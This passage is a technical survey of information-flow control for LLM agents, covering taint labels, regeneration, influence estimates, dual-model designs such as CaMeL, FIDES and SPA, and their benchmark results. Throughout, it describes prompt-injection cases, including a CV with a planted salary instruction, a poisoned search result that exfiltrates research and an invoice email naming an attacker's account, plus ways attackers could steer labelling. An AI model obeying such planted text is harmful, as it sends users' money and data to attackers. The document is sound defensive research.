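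Long-running agents' memories are another source of overtainting. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes session-wide labels as sound but unusable, since one untrusted web excerpt taints everything the agent remembers from that session.

None of these figures measures how many labels were wrong. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) comes closer, for programs that insert a model's output into ordinary code. Three reviewers paired inputs to the prompt with sensitive operations in the code and judged, for each pair, whether text from the input could reach the operation. Tainting every output of the model caught all the real flows, but only 31.2 percent of the pairs it flagged were real flows. The share would differ in another sample, particularly for agents, but it suggests most of the labels this rule attaches may be unnecessary.

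### Can a better arrangement of agents contain the labels?

If one conversation becomes tainted so easily, a natural response is to divide the work among several agents, so that a label acquired by one needn't reach the others. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this division without running any language model. Each task is a random set of 4 to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator distributes the calls among the agents and marks some as sensitive. Once an agent makes a sensitive call, or receives or relays labelled information, it keeps the sensitive label.

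The team measured the loss of usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduce the sensitive label or run while their agent already carries it:

```
loss(task, arrangement)   = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls
excess(task, arrangement) = loss(task, arrangement) - loss(task, ideal arrangement)
```

The ideal arrangement links two agents directly whenever one needs a result from the other, and has no other links. So the excess is the part of the loss that a better arrangement could avoid.

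Direct links between agents mattered most. In a star, all messages go through a central agent, which picks up labels from what it relays. With 5 agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, the star's excess loss was about 5 percentage points, compared with 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, did as well as the ideal. Across nine arrangements, the loss fell with increasing *density*, the share of possible links that exist (a rank correlation of −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). The loss rose with the average number of steps between two agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive.

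Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent could taint only a smaller share of the work. But a mesh of 5 agents has 10 links to monitor, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped too. Even in the ideal arrangement, a substantial loss remained, because a call that needs a sensitive result must take on its label, and the agent then carries that label into its later calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss and that systems also need safe ways to lower labels.

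The correlations are less informative than they look because they rest on nine arrangements, and the simulator's rules make relaying spread labels, so an advantage for direct links was expected. The loss is also only a stand-in for usefulness, since it counts a tainted scroll the same as a tainted payment and doesn't record whether the task failed. Real agents can choose another route when a call is blocked, and real tasks are not random graphs. The team leaves tests on real workloads to future work.

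The conclusion that some loss is unavoidable is safer because it follows from the join itself, and it applies more strongly to a computer-use agent. If each new screenshot contains something untrusted, every call introduces the label, and the measured loss is 100 percent in any arrangement. Dividing the work could help only if some agents never looked at the screen, but under the conservative rule, any message from an agent that looked at it would carry the screen's label to them.

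## Can a label follow only the inputs that mattered?

In the invoice example, the policy blocked a harmless click on the bank's window because a stranger's email was on the same screen. If a system could establish that the email did not influence the click, it could drop the email's label and allow the click.

Some researchers remove an untrusted input, such as an email, then run the model again and use only the new output. That output can't contain anything copied from the email, because the model didn't receive it in the second run. Others keep the original output and estimate how much each input contributed to it. This is less secure, because the estimate can be wrong and the email's sender can try to cause the error.

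### Removing inputs and running the model again

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reruns a model on fewer documents. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The usual join of the two pages' labels makes the answer untrusted, although the trusted page was enough to answer the question.

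With only two labels, the method works roughly like this:

```
full = model(request, trusted + untrusted)
loss = score(full, given trusted + untrusted) - score(full, given trusted)

if loss <= tolerance:
    return model(request, trusted), label = trusted
else:
    return full, label = untrusted
```

The score is the negative of *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model. A small drop in the score means that the original answer is about as likely without the untrusted documents. Even then, the system discards that answer and generates a new one from the trusted documents alone. If the score was misleading, the new answer may be worse, but it still contains nothing from the documents left out.

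With more labels, the system starts from the join of all the documents' labels and moves step by step to less restrictive ones, keeping only the documents that each label allows. It stops when the loss becomes too large. If several labels pass the test and none is less restrictive than the others, the application has to choose.

The tests of the search used Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, each question came with 14 documents about invented people, and the search had to find every minimal set of documents that could answer it. There were about 16,000 possible sets per question, and the search was exactly right for 86 percent of the questions. On pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not, the smaller model allowed a correct lower label in 57 percent of the cases where one existed, and the larger model in 39 percent.

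The third dataset had 40 hand-written conversations in which an assistant searches the web, email or a calendar. A lower label was possible in 20 of them, and the search found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 and 16, respectively. The regenerated answers matched the reference answers as well as the originals did when the untrusted document was unnecessary, but the match dropped by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was necessary.

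Suppose the invoice email reached the agent as a separate text. Rerunning the model without it would probably produce the same click on the bank's window, and that click could then carry a trusted label. The payment would keep its untrusted label, because without the email the model has no account number. The method can remove the untrusted label only from actions that don't depend on the untrusted text.

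Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, object to the number of extra model calls the search needs, which they estimate at 16 to 64 for a typical set of four to six labels. In their own system, a screener goes through the whole history in one step and marks the parts that matter for the next tool call. The system blanks out the rest, so the call takes only the labels of what remains. If those labels still violate the policy, the user has to confirm the call. For example, a user who asked the agent to look up a recipe and buy the ingredients would have to confirm the purchase, because the shopping list has to come from an untrusted website.

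One version of the screener is a second language model that judges which parts are relevant. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much harder the output would be to predict if a given input word were hidden. To test whether these scores reveal dependence, the team computed them for 3,424 pairs of an input and a tool call. When the call didn't depend on the input, 74 to 86 percent of the scores were below 0.2, but so were 14 percent of the scores for dependent calls in runs by GPT-4o and 44 percent in runs by Claude. A simple cut-off at 0.2 would therefore miss many dependencies, though the trained network may do better.

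The model doesn't receive the blanked-out text when it writes the call, so a missed dependency is more likely to make the call worse than to make it unsafe. On AgentDojo, the system stopped every attack that violated the policy and reduced the number of completed tasks by less than 2 percent. In a separate test of accidental privacy leaks, it allowed the same calls as an ideal screener in all but one task.

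### What the attacker can still choose

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that their method is safe even if an attacker misleads the search, because the system, not the model, controls which documents go into the final run. This holds for the content of the answer. But the `if` in the code above depends on `full`, which the model produced from all the documents, so untrusted text can influence whether the answer gets a trusted label.

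Suppose a policy allows a payment only when its label is trusted. An attacker can add distracting text that changes the full answer, so the loss exceeds the tolerance and the payment stays blocked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a degradation of service. The attacker can't change the payee but can decide whether the payment happens. Strict noninterference forbids that influence. The first section's taint tracker had the same gap, since the label on `leak` depended on the secret that the label was supposed to protect.

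The power to block a payment may be tolerable, because someone who can send the agent email can often disrupt its work anyway. Richer sets of labels create a more serious problem. Suppose two internal departments publish delivery addresses in documents with different labels, and one address is out of date. An attacker's text might cause the search to select the old address. The attacker would then have chosen the source of the address, even though the resulting order contained only text from an approved source. Each choice among *n* possible answers gives the attacker up to log₂ *n* bits of control.

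When labels protect secrecy, the same dependence leaks information. The system releases a public answer only if the secret documents made little difference to the full answer, so the reader learns something about the secrets from whether the answer arrives. A reader who can ask many questions can learn more with each one.

Screening individual passages carries a further risk if the screener can also remove trusted text. Suppose a user's note forbids paying new suppliers without a purchase order. If an attacker's email caused the screener to remove this note as irrelevant, the agent could make such a payment from trusted text alone, but only because of the attacker's email. The two-label version of Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this risk because it keeps every trusted document.

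A system can close all these gaps by fixing the label before it runs the model. If it knows that the next action must be trusted, it can give the model only trusted documents and never compute the answer from all the documents. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this option and compare their approach to *secure multi-execution*, an older technique that runs a program once for each label and replaces the forbidden inputs with dummy values. Neither the answer nor its label then depends on untrusted text, as long as the earlier steps, including the search that fetched the trusted documents, didn't depend on it either. However, the system can't check whether it left out something the task needed, because that check would reintroduce the dependence on untrusted text.

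### Estimating influence and keeping the output

Running the model again takes time and can change the answer. An estimate of influence avoids both problems and can be graded, so that a word with a tiny effect counts for less than an instruction that the model obeyed. *Geometric Information Flow* (GIF), from Columbia University, is one such measure (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026). It defines a passage's influence by adding a little random noise to the numbers that represent the passage inside the model, then measuring how much the next token reveals about that noise. If the token would be the same whatever the noise, the influence is zero.

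Computing this quantity exactly is impractical for a large model, so the team uses an approximation that gives

```
flow(passage) = 1/2 · log det(I + τM)

where   M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
        F = diag(p) − p pᵀ
```

Here τ is the size of the noise, and `J` describes how the model's last internal state responds to small changes in the passage. `W` turns that state into a score for every possible next token, and `p` contains the resulting probabilities. The matrix `M` is large when a small change in the passage shifts those probabilities a lot.

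In the team's example, an agent screening job applicants reads a CV that contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and it obeys. Of the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to everything else.

Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the true flow is at most this measure plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee therefore covers small disturbances of the existing text. It doesn't cover deleting or replacing the passage, which is the comparison that noninterference requires.

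If the model is almost certain of the next token, `p` is close to 1 for that token and close to 0 for the rest, so `F` and the measured flow from every passage are almost zero. But the model may be certain because an attacker's instruction was so clear, so a low score can't justify dropping a label. This affects comparisons between passages less, because the same `F` applies to all of them.

The team used such comparisons in its tests. For each tool call, it ranked the input tokens by influence and counted how many of the top ones belonged to an injected instruction or to private data, whose locations are marked in the benchmarks. It then measured how well this count separated runs with a violation from runs without one, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The attention screener in the table is the team's reimplementation of the one by Zhong and colleagues.

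| Separation using the 50 top-ranked tokens, average of six models | GIF | Attention screener |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (private data in browser tasks) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The result was weakest in the browser, which is the closest of the three settings to a computer-use agent. A deployed system also wouldn't know where the injected instruction is, so a more realistic test used GIF to highlight the one to three most influential passages and had a language model allow or deny the call. The model's accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.22 times that of the same model reading the whole run. With one highlighted passage, it used 63 to 73 percent fewer tokens on the two prompt-injection benchmarks. This makes GIF a good way to direct a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer is again a model that reads text the attacker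 may have written.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests going further and replacing fixed labels with graded ones that record how much information an output carries about each source. It still describes how to pass labels through a language model as an open problem. With graded labels, someone would have to set a threshold, and an attacker could try to stay under it by spreading its influence over many steps.

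*AgentKernel* applies minimal labels to an agent's individual memories, instead of giving a whole session one label. The system splits the conversation into segments with known sources, extracts possible memories and finds which segments support each one. It then searches for the least restrictive labels whose segments still support the memory, with a tolerance like the one Siddiqui and colleagues use. A memory of the user's preference can then stay trusted and public, even if the same session included a private email and a web excerpt.

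The procedure as described doesn't regenerate the memory from the chosen segments alone, so its safety depends on attributing each memory to the right source. *AgentKernel* concedes that an attacker can blur the boundaries between segments so that a label comes out too low, an error that can't happen with a session-wide label. It accepts this risk for usability and relies on separate limits on what tools may do. Those limits could stop a tool from opening a forbidden file, but they would help less if a false memory led the agent to misuse a permitted tool.

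Some recent enforcement systems have kept the conservative rule. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, joins the labels of the agent's context, every file a command reads and every network source. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticizes Siddiqui and colleagues for computing labels without enforcing any privacy check. Its own system, FlowSeal, tracks private records conservatively, then gives a checking model the outgoing text and all the records that may have contributed to it. The checker can recognize a paraphrase, but its verdict is still a model's judgment. Costa and colleagues write that regeneration would fit their framework, but they left it out for simplicity.

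### Tracing a flow after the run

An auditor that examines a finished run can use the complete log and doesn't have to decide in time to stop an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an auditor, NeuroTaint. It checks whether content from an untrusted source appeared in a sensitive tool call or caused the call.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph with a node for each tool call and edges that carry labels from one call to the next. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves it, even days later. NeuroTaint then uses the graph to list the sources that could have contributed to each sensitive call.

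The auditor compares the call's arguments with those sources, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it had added to the source's text when the agent read it.
2. It measures the longest sequence that the source and the argument share, and reports a flow if this covers at least 15 percent of the shorter text.
3. It compares their meanings using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This can catch a paraphrase or a translation.
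4. It splits a long source into short pieces and compares each one, because a planted sentence has little effect on the embedding of a whole web page.

If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint checks for an implicit flow. It replaces the source with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and uses a judge model to assess whether the agent would still have made the same call. In one of the team's cases, a poisoned search result led an agent to send its research to an outside address. What the agent sent didn't have to contain any of the result's wording. NeuroTaint detects the flow if the model judges that the call wouldn't have happened without the search result.

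This resembles regeneration but gives weaker evidence, because the judge predicts what the agent would have done. The judge's prompt also includes the original history, so an attacker's text could skew its prediction. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If two emails contained the same instruction, the agent might still make the call with either one replaced, and the test could miss the influence of both.

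Cai and colleagues evaluated the auditor on TaintBench, their set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.935 (the share of real flows it found). Their harmonic mean, F1, was 0.928. A baseline modeled on FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, had an F1 of 0.522.

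| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow within a session | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Implicit flow | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow, but the source and the call share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, and the model could have known the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| No flow, other controls | 180 | 1 | 94 |

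NeuroTaint's results are similar for all three kinds of flow, and the saved labels clearly help across sessions. In ten of its 13 misses, repeated rewording or storage in memory had weakened the similarity to the source.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the call merely shared a topic, so its tests don't distinguish similarity from influence in them. These false alarms are worrying because such cases, though only 3.5 percent of the benchmark, may be common in practice. For example, an email about an invoice and a user's request to pay that invoice naturally use the same words.

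The comparison with FIDES also needs care because FIDES blocks actions before they happen, while NeuroTaint reports flows afterwards, too late to stop a payment. The baseline also behaves differently from the conservative rule, which would taint every call that follows an untrusted input in the same session. Flagging all 400 scenarios would give an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's score. The baseline raised no alarms on four frameworks, including both browser agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, and those four frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how many flows a conservative label would miss.

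The two systems performed almost identically on two benchmarks by other teams, which label unsafe actions instead of flows. The settings on TaintBench may also have favored NeuroTaint. NeuroTaint's threshold for similarity in meaning was 0.60 in ordinary comparisons but 0.95 under the policies for safe control scenarios. If those policies applied only to scenarios without a flow, the precision is overstated, because an auditor of real runs wouldn't know in advance which ones were safe.

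The benchmark's labels describe the flow that each scenario was designed to produce, whether or not it happened. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, which Cai and colleagues attribute largely to the model stopping attacks before they reached a sensitive call. The audit takes only about a quarter of a second per run, so it could help an operator investigate incidents and find policies that need tightening.

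### Regions of a screenshot

None of these works reports an analysis of how regions within an image influence the output. Cai and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks through images, and the tests of the other methods use documents, messages and text tokens. TaintBench includes browser scenarios, but its auditor compares the text in the log rather than image regions.

Extending GIF to screenshots would require adding the noise to the pixels, not just applying its formula to image tokens. An encoder may already have mixed the email into the token at the "Send" button, so a high score for that token could reflect the email. Even with noise in the pixels, the result would be an estimate for small changes.

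Regeneration should carry over more directly. A system could paint over the email before the encoder processes the screenshot, then run the model on what remains. Removing the email's tokens after the encoder has run would be too late. If the model still clicked on the bank's window, the email's text could not have influenced the click, although the shape of the painted area could still reveal the email's size and position. Removing the whole screenshot would leave the agent unable to find the window, so the system would first have to know which pixels belong to the email.

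## Can hiding untrusted data from the planner keep it free to act?

Regeneration and influence estimates start from a model that has already read the untrusted email. A different approach keeps the email away from the model that chooses the actions, so that model's context stays trusted and the policy need not block its later calls. But most tasks involving an email require some model to read it.

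### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

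Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model writes a reply that contains `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply. The privileged model never receives any of the email's text.

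The summary is as untrusted as the email, since an injected instruction could make the quarantined model repeat it. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", partly because one programming mistake that let untrusted text through would undo all the protection. The proposal also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker could trick the user into pasting harmful text.

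Another gap is that the pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them, as Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without departing from its plan.

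### CaMeL: a program written in advance

The DeepMind team's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. If the unpaid invoice arrived through an email function instead of on a screen, the program might be:

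```
email   = get_latest_email()
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", email, type=text)
amount  = ask_quarantined("How much is due?", email, type=number)
pay(account, amount)
```

CaMeL runs this in its own interpreter, which attaches *capabilities* to each value, tags that record the value's sources and who may receive it. Since `account` and `amount` come from `email`, both carry its untrusted source. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the tool's policy. The policy for `pay` might allow payments to accounts the user has approved before and require the user's approval for any others.

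A later step that used nothing from the email, such as adding a fixed reminder to the user's calendar, would not require such a question. With the basic planner, reading the email would have blocked that step too.

The email's author can't add a step either, because the privileged model wrote the program before CaMeL fetched the email. This guarantee, called *control-flow integrity*, means that only actions written by the trusted planner can run, in an order it set. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can still determine which branch of an `if` runs, but the planner wrote both branches.

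Because the planner writes the program first, it must know the format of each tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full output description to every tool in their tests, as the CaMeL team had done. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method to screens, which have no fixed format.

When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner try again. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that this retry loop runs outside the interpreter that checks the policies. Each new attempt starts without taint, even though it depends on error messages from the previous one. Untrusted data that cause an error can therefore influence the next program through an implicit flow that the tags don't record.

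Refused calls can leak information too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs about small example agents. In one agent, the tags stop every forbidden message, whatever the quarantined model returns, but an attacker who could see the refused requests with their arguments would still learn about the user's private notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in this example.

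Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and *SPA* notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these policies apply to individual steps, so they can't naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually confirm or cancel every provisional booking.

Control-flow integrity does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no tool policies. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' records from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator's planner never read the records, but the program it wrote put the summary into the request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction.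 An instruction planted in the database thus reached the notification agent's planner, which added an email to an outside address to its plan.

The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. When one agent instructs another, the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Values keep their tags when they move between agents.

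### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the context

CaMeL keeps all tool results from the planner, including harmless ones. FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, hides a result only if showing it would make the context label more restrictive:

```
for each field in the tool's result:
    if label(field) may flow into the context:
        show the field to the planner
    else:
        store the field and its label in a new variable
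        show the planner only the variable's name
```

FIDES can leave an email's arrival time visible to the planner while replacing the body with a variable. When the planner uses that variable in a tool call, FIDES inserts the stored text along with that text's label. The call can then be trusted even if one of its arguments is not, which isn't possible with the basic planner.

FIDES also plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program, and it has two tools for looking inside a variable. `inspect` shows the contents to the planner and taints the context. `query_llm` sends the contents to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable, labelled with the join of the context label and the labels of the variables used in the query.

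Costa and colleagues compare planners on the task of summarizing the three latest emails and sending the summary to a colleague. In the table below, the policy for `send_message` requires the call and the recipient to be trusted, but the message can be untrusted. We assume that the colleague may read the emails, so only integrity matters.

| Planner | Step | Label of the call | Context afterwards | Result |
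|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | `read_emails(3)` | trusted | untrusted | the emails enter the conversation |
| Basic | `send_message(colleague, summary)` | untrusted | untrusted | blocked |
| Variable-passing | `read_emails(3)` | trusted | trusted | the emails go into `#emails` |
| Variable-passing | `inspect(#emails)` | trusted | untrusted | the emails enter the conversation |
| Variable-passing | `send_message(colleague, summary)` | untrusted | untrusted | blocked |
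| With a quarantined model | `read_emails(3)` | trusted | trusted | the emails go into `#emails` |
| With a quarantined model | `query_llm("Summarize", #emails)` | trusted | trusted | an untrusted summary goes into `#summary` |
| With a quarantined model | `send_message(colleague, #summary)` | trusted | trusted | allowed |

The variable-passing planner could have forwarded the emails unread by putting `#emails` in the message. But a model has to read the emails to summarize them, and only the quarantined model can do that without tainting the planner. A malicious email can still make the summary empty or false, but it can't change the recipient or trigger another call.

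Sometimes the planner needs to learn something from the data. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if one of the emails requests a meeting. The planner has to find out whether there is such a request, but it doesn't need to see the wording. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a given type, and it adds that type to the label. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

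```
bool  ⊑  enum["a", "b", "c"]  ⊑  string
```

A yes-or-no answer drawn from a stranger's email would have the label `((untrusted, public), bool)`. A policy can allow the planner to act on an answer with this label but not on free text from the same email, because the answer lets the sender control only one bit. Such a policy has a form of endorsement built into it. The harm the sender can do with that bit depends on what the planner uses it to decide.

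In the meeting example, the planner inspects the bit. If it is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting details and passes them to the calendar tool in a variable. The planner never reads the details, but they are still untrusted, so the email's sender can choose the date and the participants.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the data contain. The calls may refer to variables, so forwarding three unread emails qualifies. If `solutions(t, d)` is the set of sequences that solve task `t` when the stored data are `d`, the definition is:

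```
there is a sequence s such that, for every possible d,
    s is in solutions(t, d)
```

A task is *data-dependent* if no such sequence exists. The email summary is data-independent as long as the planner can call a quarantined model. The meeting task is data-dependent because the correct calls depend on whether anyone asked for a meeting. But both possibilities are known in advance, so a CaMeL program can handle them with an `if`, and FIDES needs only one bit to choose between them.

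A request to complete everything on today's to-do list is much harder. The list could call for any tool with any arguments, so the planner can't write a branch for each possibility, and a small set of categories can't represent them all. The planner has to read the list to choose its actions, but reading it makes the planner's context untrusted.

A better model would not remove this conflict. The user has let the list determine the agent's actions, which noninterference forbids if strangers can add items to the list. Someone has to approve either the list or the actions that follow from it.

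Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo as data-dependent. The share is over 40 percent for banking and messaging. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so FIDES blocks the resulting payment or account change, as intended.

### What the systems achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The table gives the share of tasks completed with policy checks on and no attack.

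| AgentDojo tasks completed, 2025 | Basic planner, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic planner, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Messaging | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

FIDES's lead over the basic planner averaged 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that tainted its context, which hurt most in travel, where the policies had already blocked little. FIDES still fell far short of an unprotected agent. With o1, the basic planner without checks averaged 84 percent across the four groups, compared with 61 percent for FIDES with checks.

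Hiding data prevented most attacks even without checks. With GPT-4o, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without checks and none with them, compared with 152 against the basic planner. The 21 succeeded because the planner could still inspect a poisoned variable and carry on.

The result depends on two choices that favoured FIDES. The team labelled a field as untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, so the labels matched the attacks in advance. The policies for tools such as `send_money` checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments, so they would let the agent pay the invoice to whatever account the email named. The tested version also left out the restricted answer types, which the team considered unnecessary for most of the tasks.

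Kolluri and colleagues published newer figures in February 2026, together with PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that tells the planner the label of its context and the policy of each tool. The planner must justify revealing a variable before it does so, and it can ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks each system completed without asking a person for anything.

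| AgentDojo tasks completed with no human input, 2026 | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks without human approval as an agent without labels completed with unlimited approvals. GPT-4o did worse with the extra instructions, so they seem to help only models that can plan around them. They also raise the cost per task. With GPT-4o, FIDES cost roughly two to four times as much as the basic planner with labels, and PRUDENTIA four to ten times as much.

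The gain was clearest on WASP, the browser benchmark where the basic planner with labels needed approval for every call. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, no attack succeeded, and with each of four models it completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Tasks such as posting a comment or upvoting a post don't require knowing what strangers have written. The team replaced users' posts with variables but left the site's own buttons visible, so the result depends on a system being able to distinguish user posts from the site's buttons.

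Later tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo found strong security but low task completion. In June 2026, *SecureClaw* reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The test ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, which may have caused some of the failures. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran the banking tasks and found that CaMeL completed 37.5 percent with policies on, about half the share it completed with them off.

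In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without tool policies on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent assigns professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion for those two by less than one further point.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without either defense, so the benchmark can't measure what isolation adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in larger tests. Isolation has drawbacks in everyday tasks, and the case for it now rests mostly on attacks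 outside the benchmark.

### SPA: agents that remember earlier requests

An agent's memory can expose the planner to untrusted data from an earlier task. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the stored text then enters the planner's context, an instruction hidden in it can redirect the agent. Even without a hidden instruction, a false account number in the invoice can send the payment to the wrong account.

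The SPA system, from August 2026, calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs, and never lets it revise the plan. This avoids the leak in CaMeL's retry loop. The planner writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, displaying text, branching and looping.

Before running a plan, SPA checks the labels throughout it, including both branches of every `if`, much as a compiler can check an ordinary program. If an untrusted email determines whether a payment happens, SPA treats the payment as untrusted even if every argument came from the user. SPA therefore covers implicit flows, which explicit secrecy leaves out. The check finishes before any tool reads the email, so the email's contents can't affect whether SPA accepts the plan.

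When a run ends, SPA stores each result's value, label and description. Later planners receive only the description, which covers the result's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. A later planner can therefore identify an available invoice without reading it. If the plan retrieves the invoice, SPA returns the value with its original label.

The team tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into several requests. "Checks" here means the label checks on the plan.

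| SPA's results, August 2026 | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, with checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, no checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, with checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped almost all the attacks, so the checks had little left to prevent. In two of the attacks counted as successful with the checks on, SPA had rejected the plan, and these two cases may account for the whole 0.2 percent.

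The checks nevertheless cut completion by about half, mostly because SPA blocks untrusted values from tools that require trusted ones. FIDES's test policies allow such values. The stricter rule protects against the false account number, which AgentDojo's planted instructions barely test, but it also stops the agent from paying legitimate invoices. *SPA* suggests recovering some of the lost tasks through separate requirements for each argument, finer labels and limited endorsement.

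Hiding the stored values reduced completion far less than the checks did. When the team turned the checks off and showed later planners the values, completion rose only from 62.5 to 65.9 percent. With the values hidden and the checks off, later plans retrieved a result from the correct earlier request in 95.4 percent of the cases where one was available. The tests are weaker evidence of security over time, because the attack rarely relied on memory.

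### From research to products

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how the company is adding these methods to its developer tools. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting that keeps a single context label and checks it before selected calls to GitHub. The setting is close to the basic planner and doesn't yet cover all tools.

The Microsoft Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, goes further by including the dual-model pattern. It can automatically put untrusted results into variables and give the planner a quarantined model to query. The planner can still reveal a variable, which taints the planner's context. If a call then violates a policy, the framework either blocks it or prompts the user, depending on how the developer configured it.

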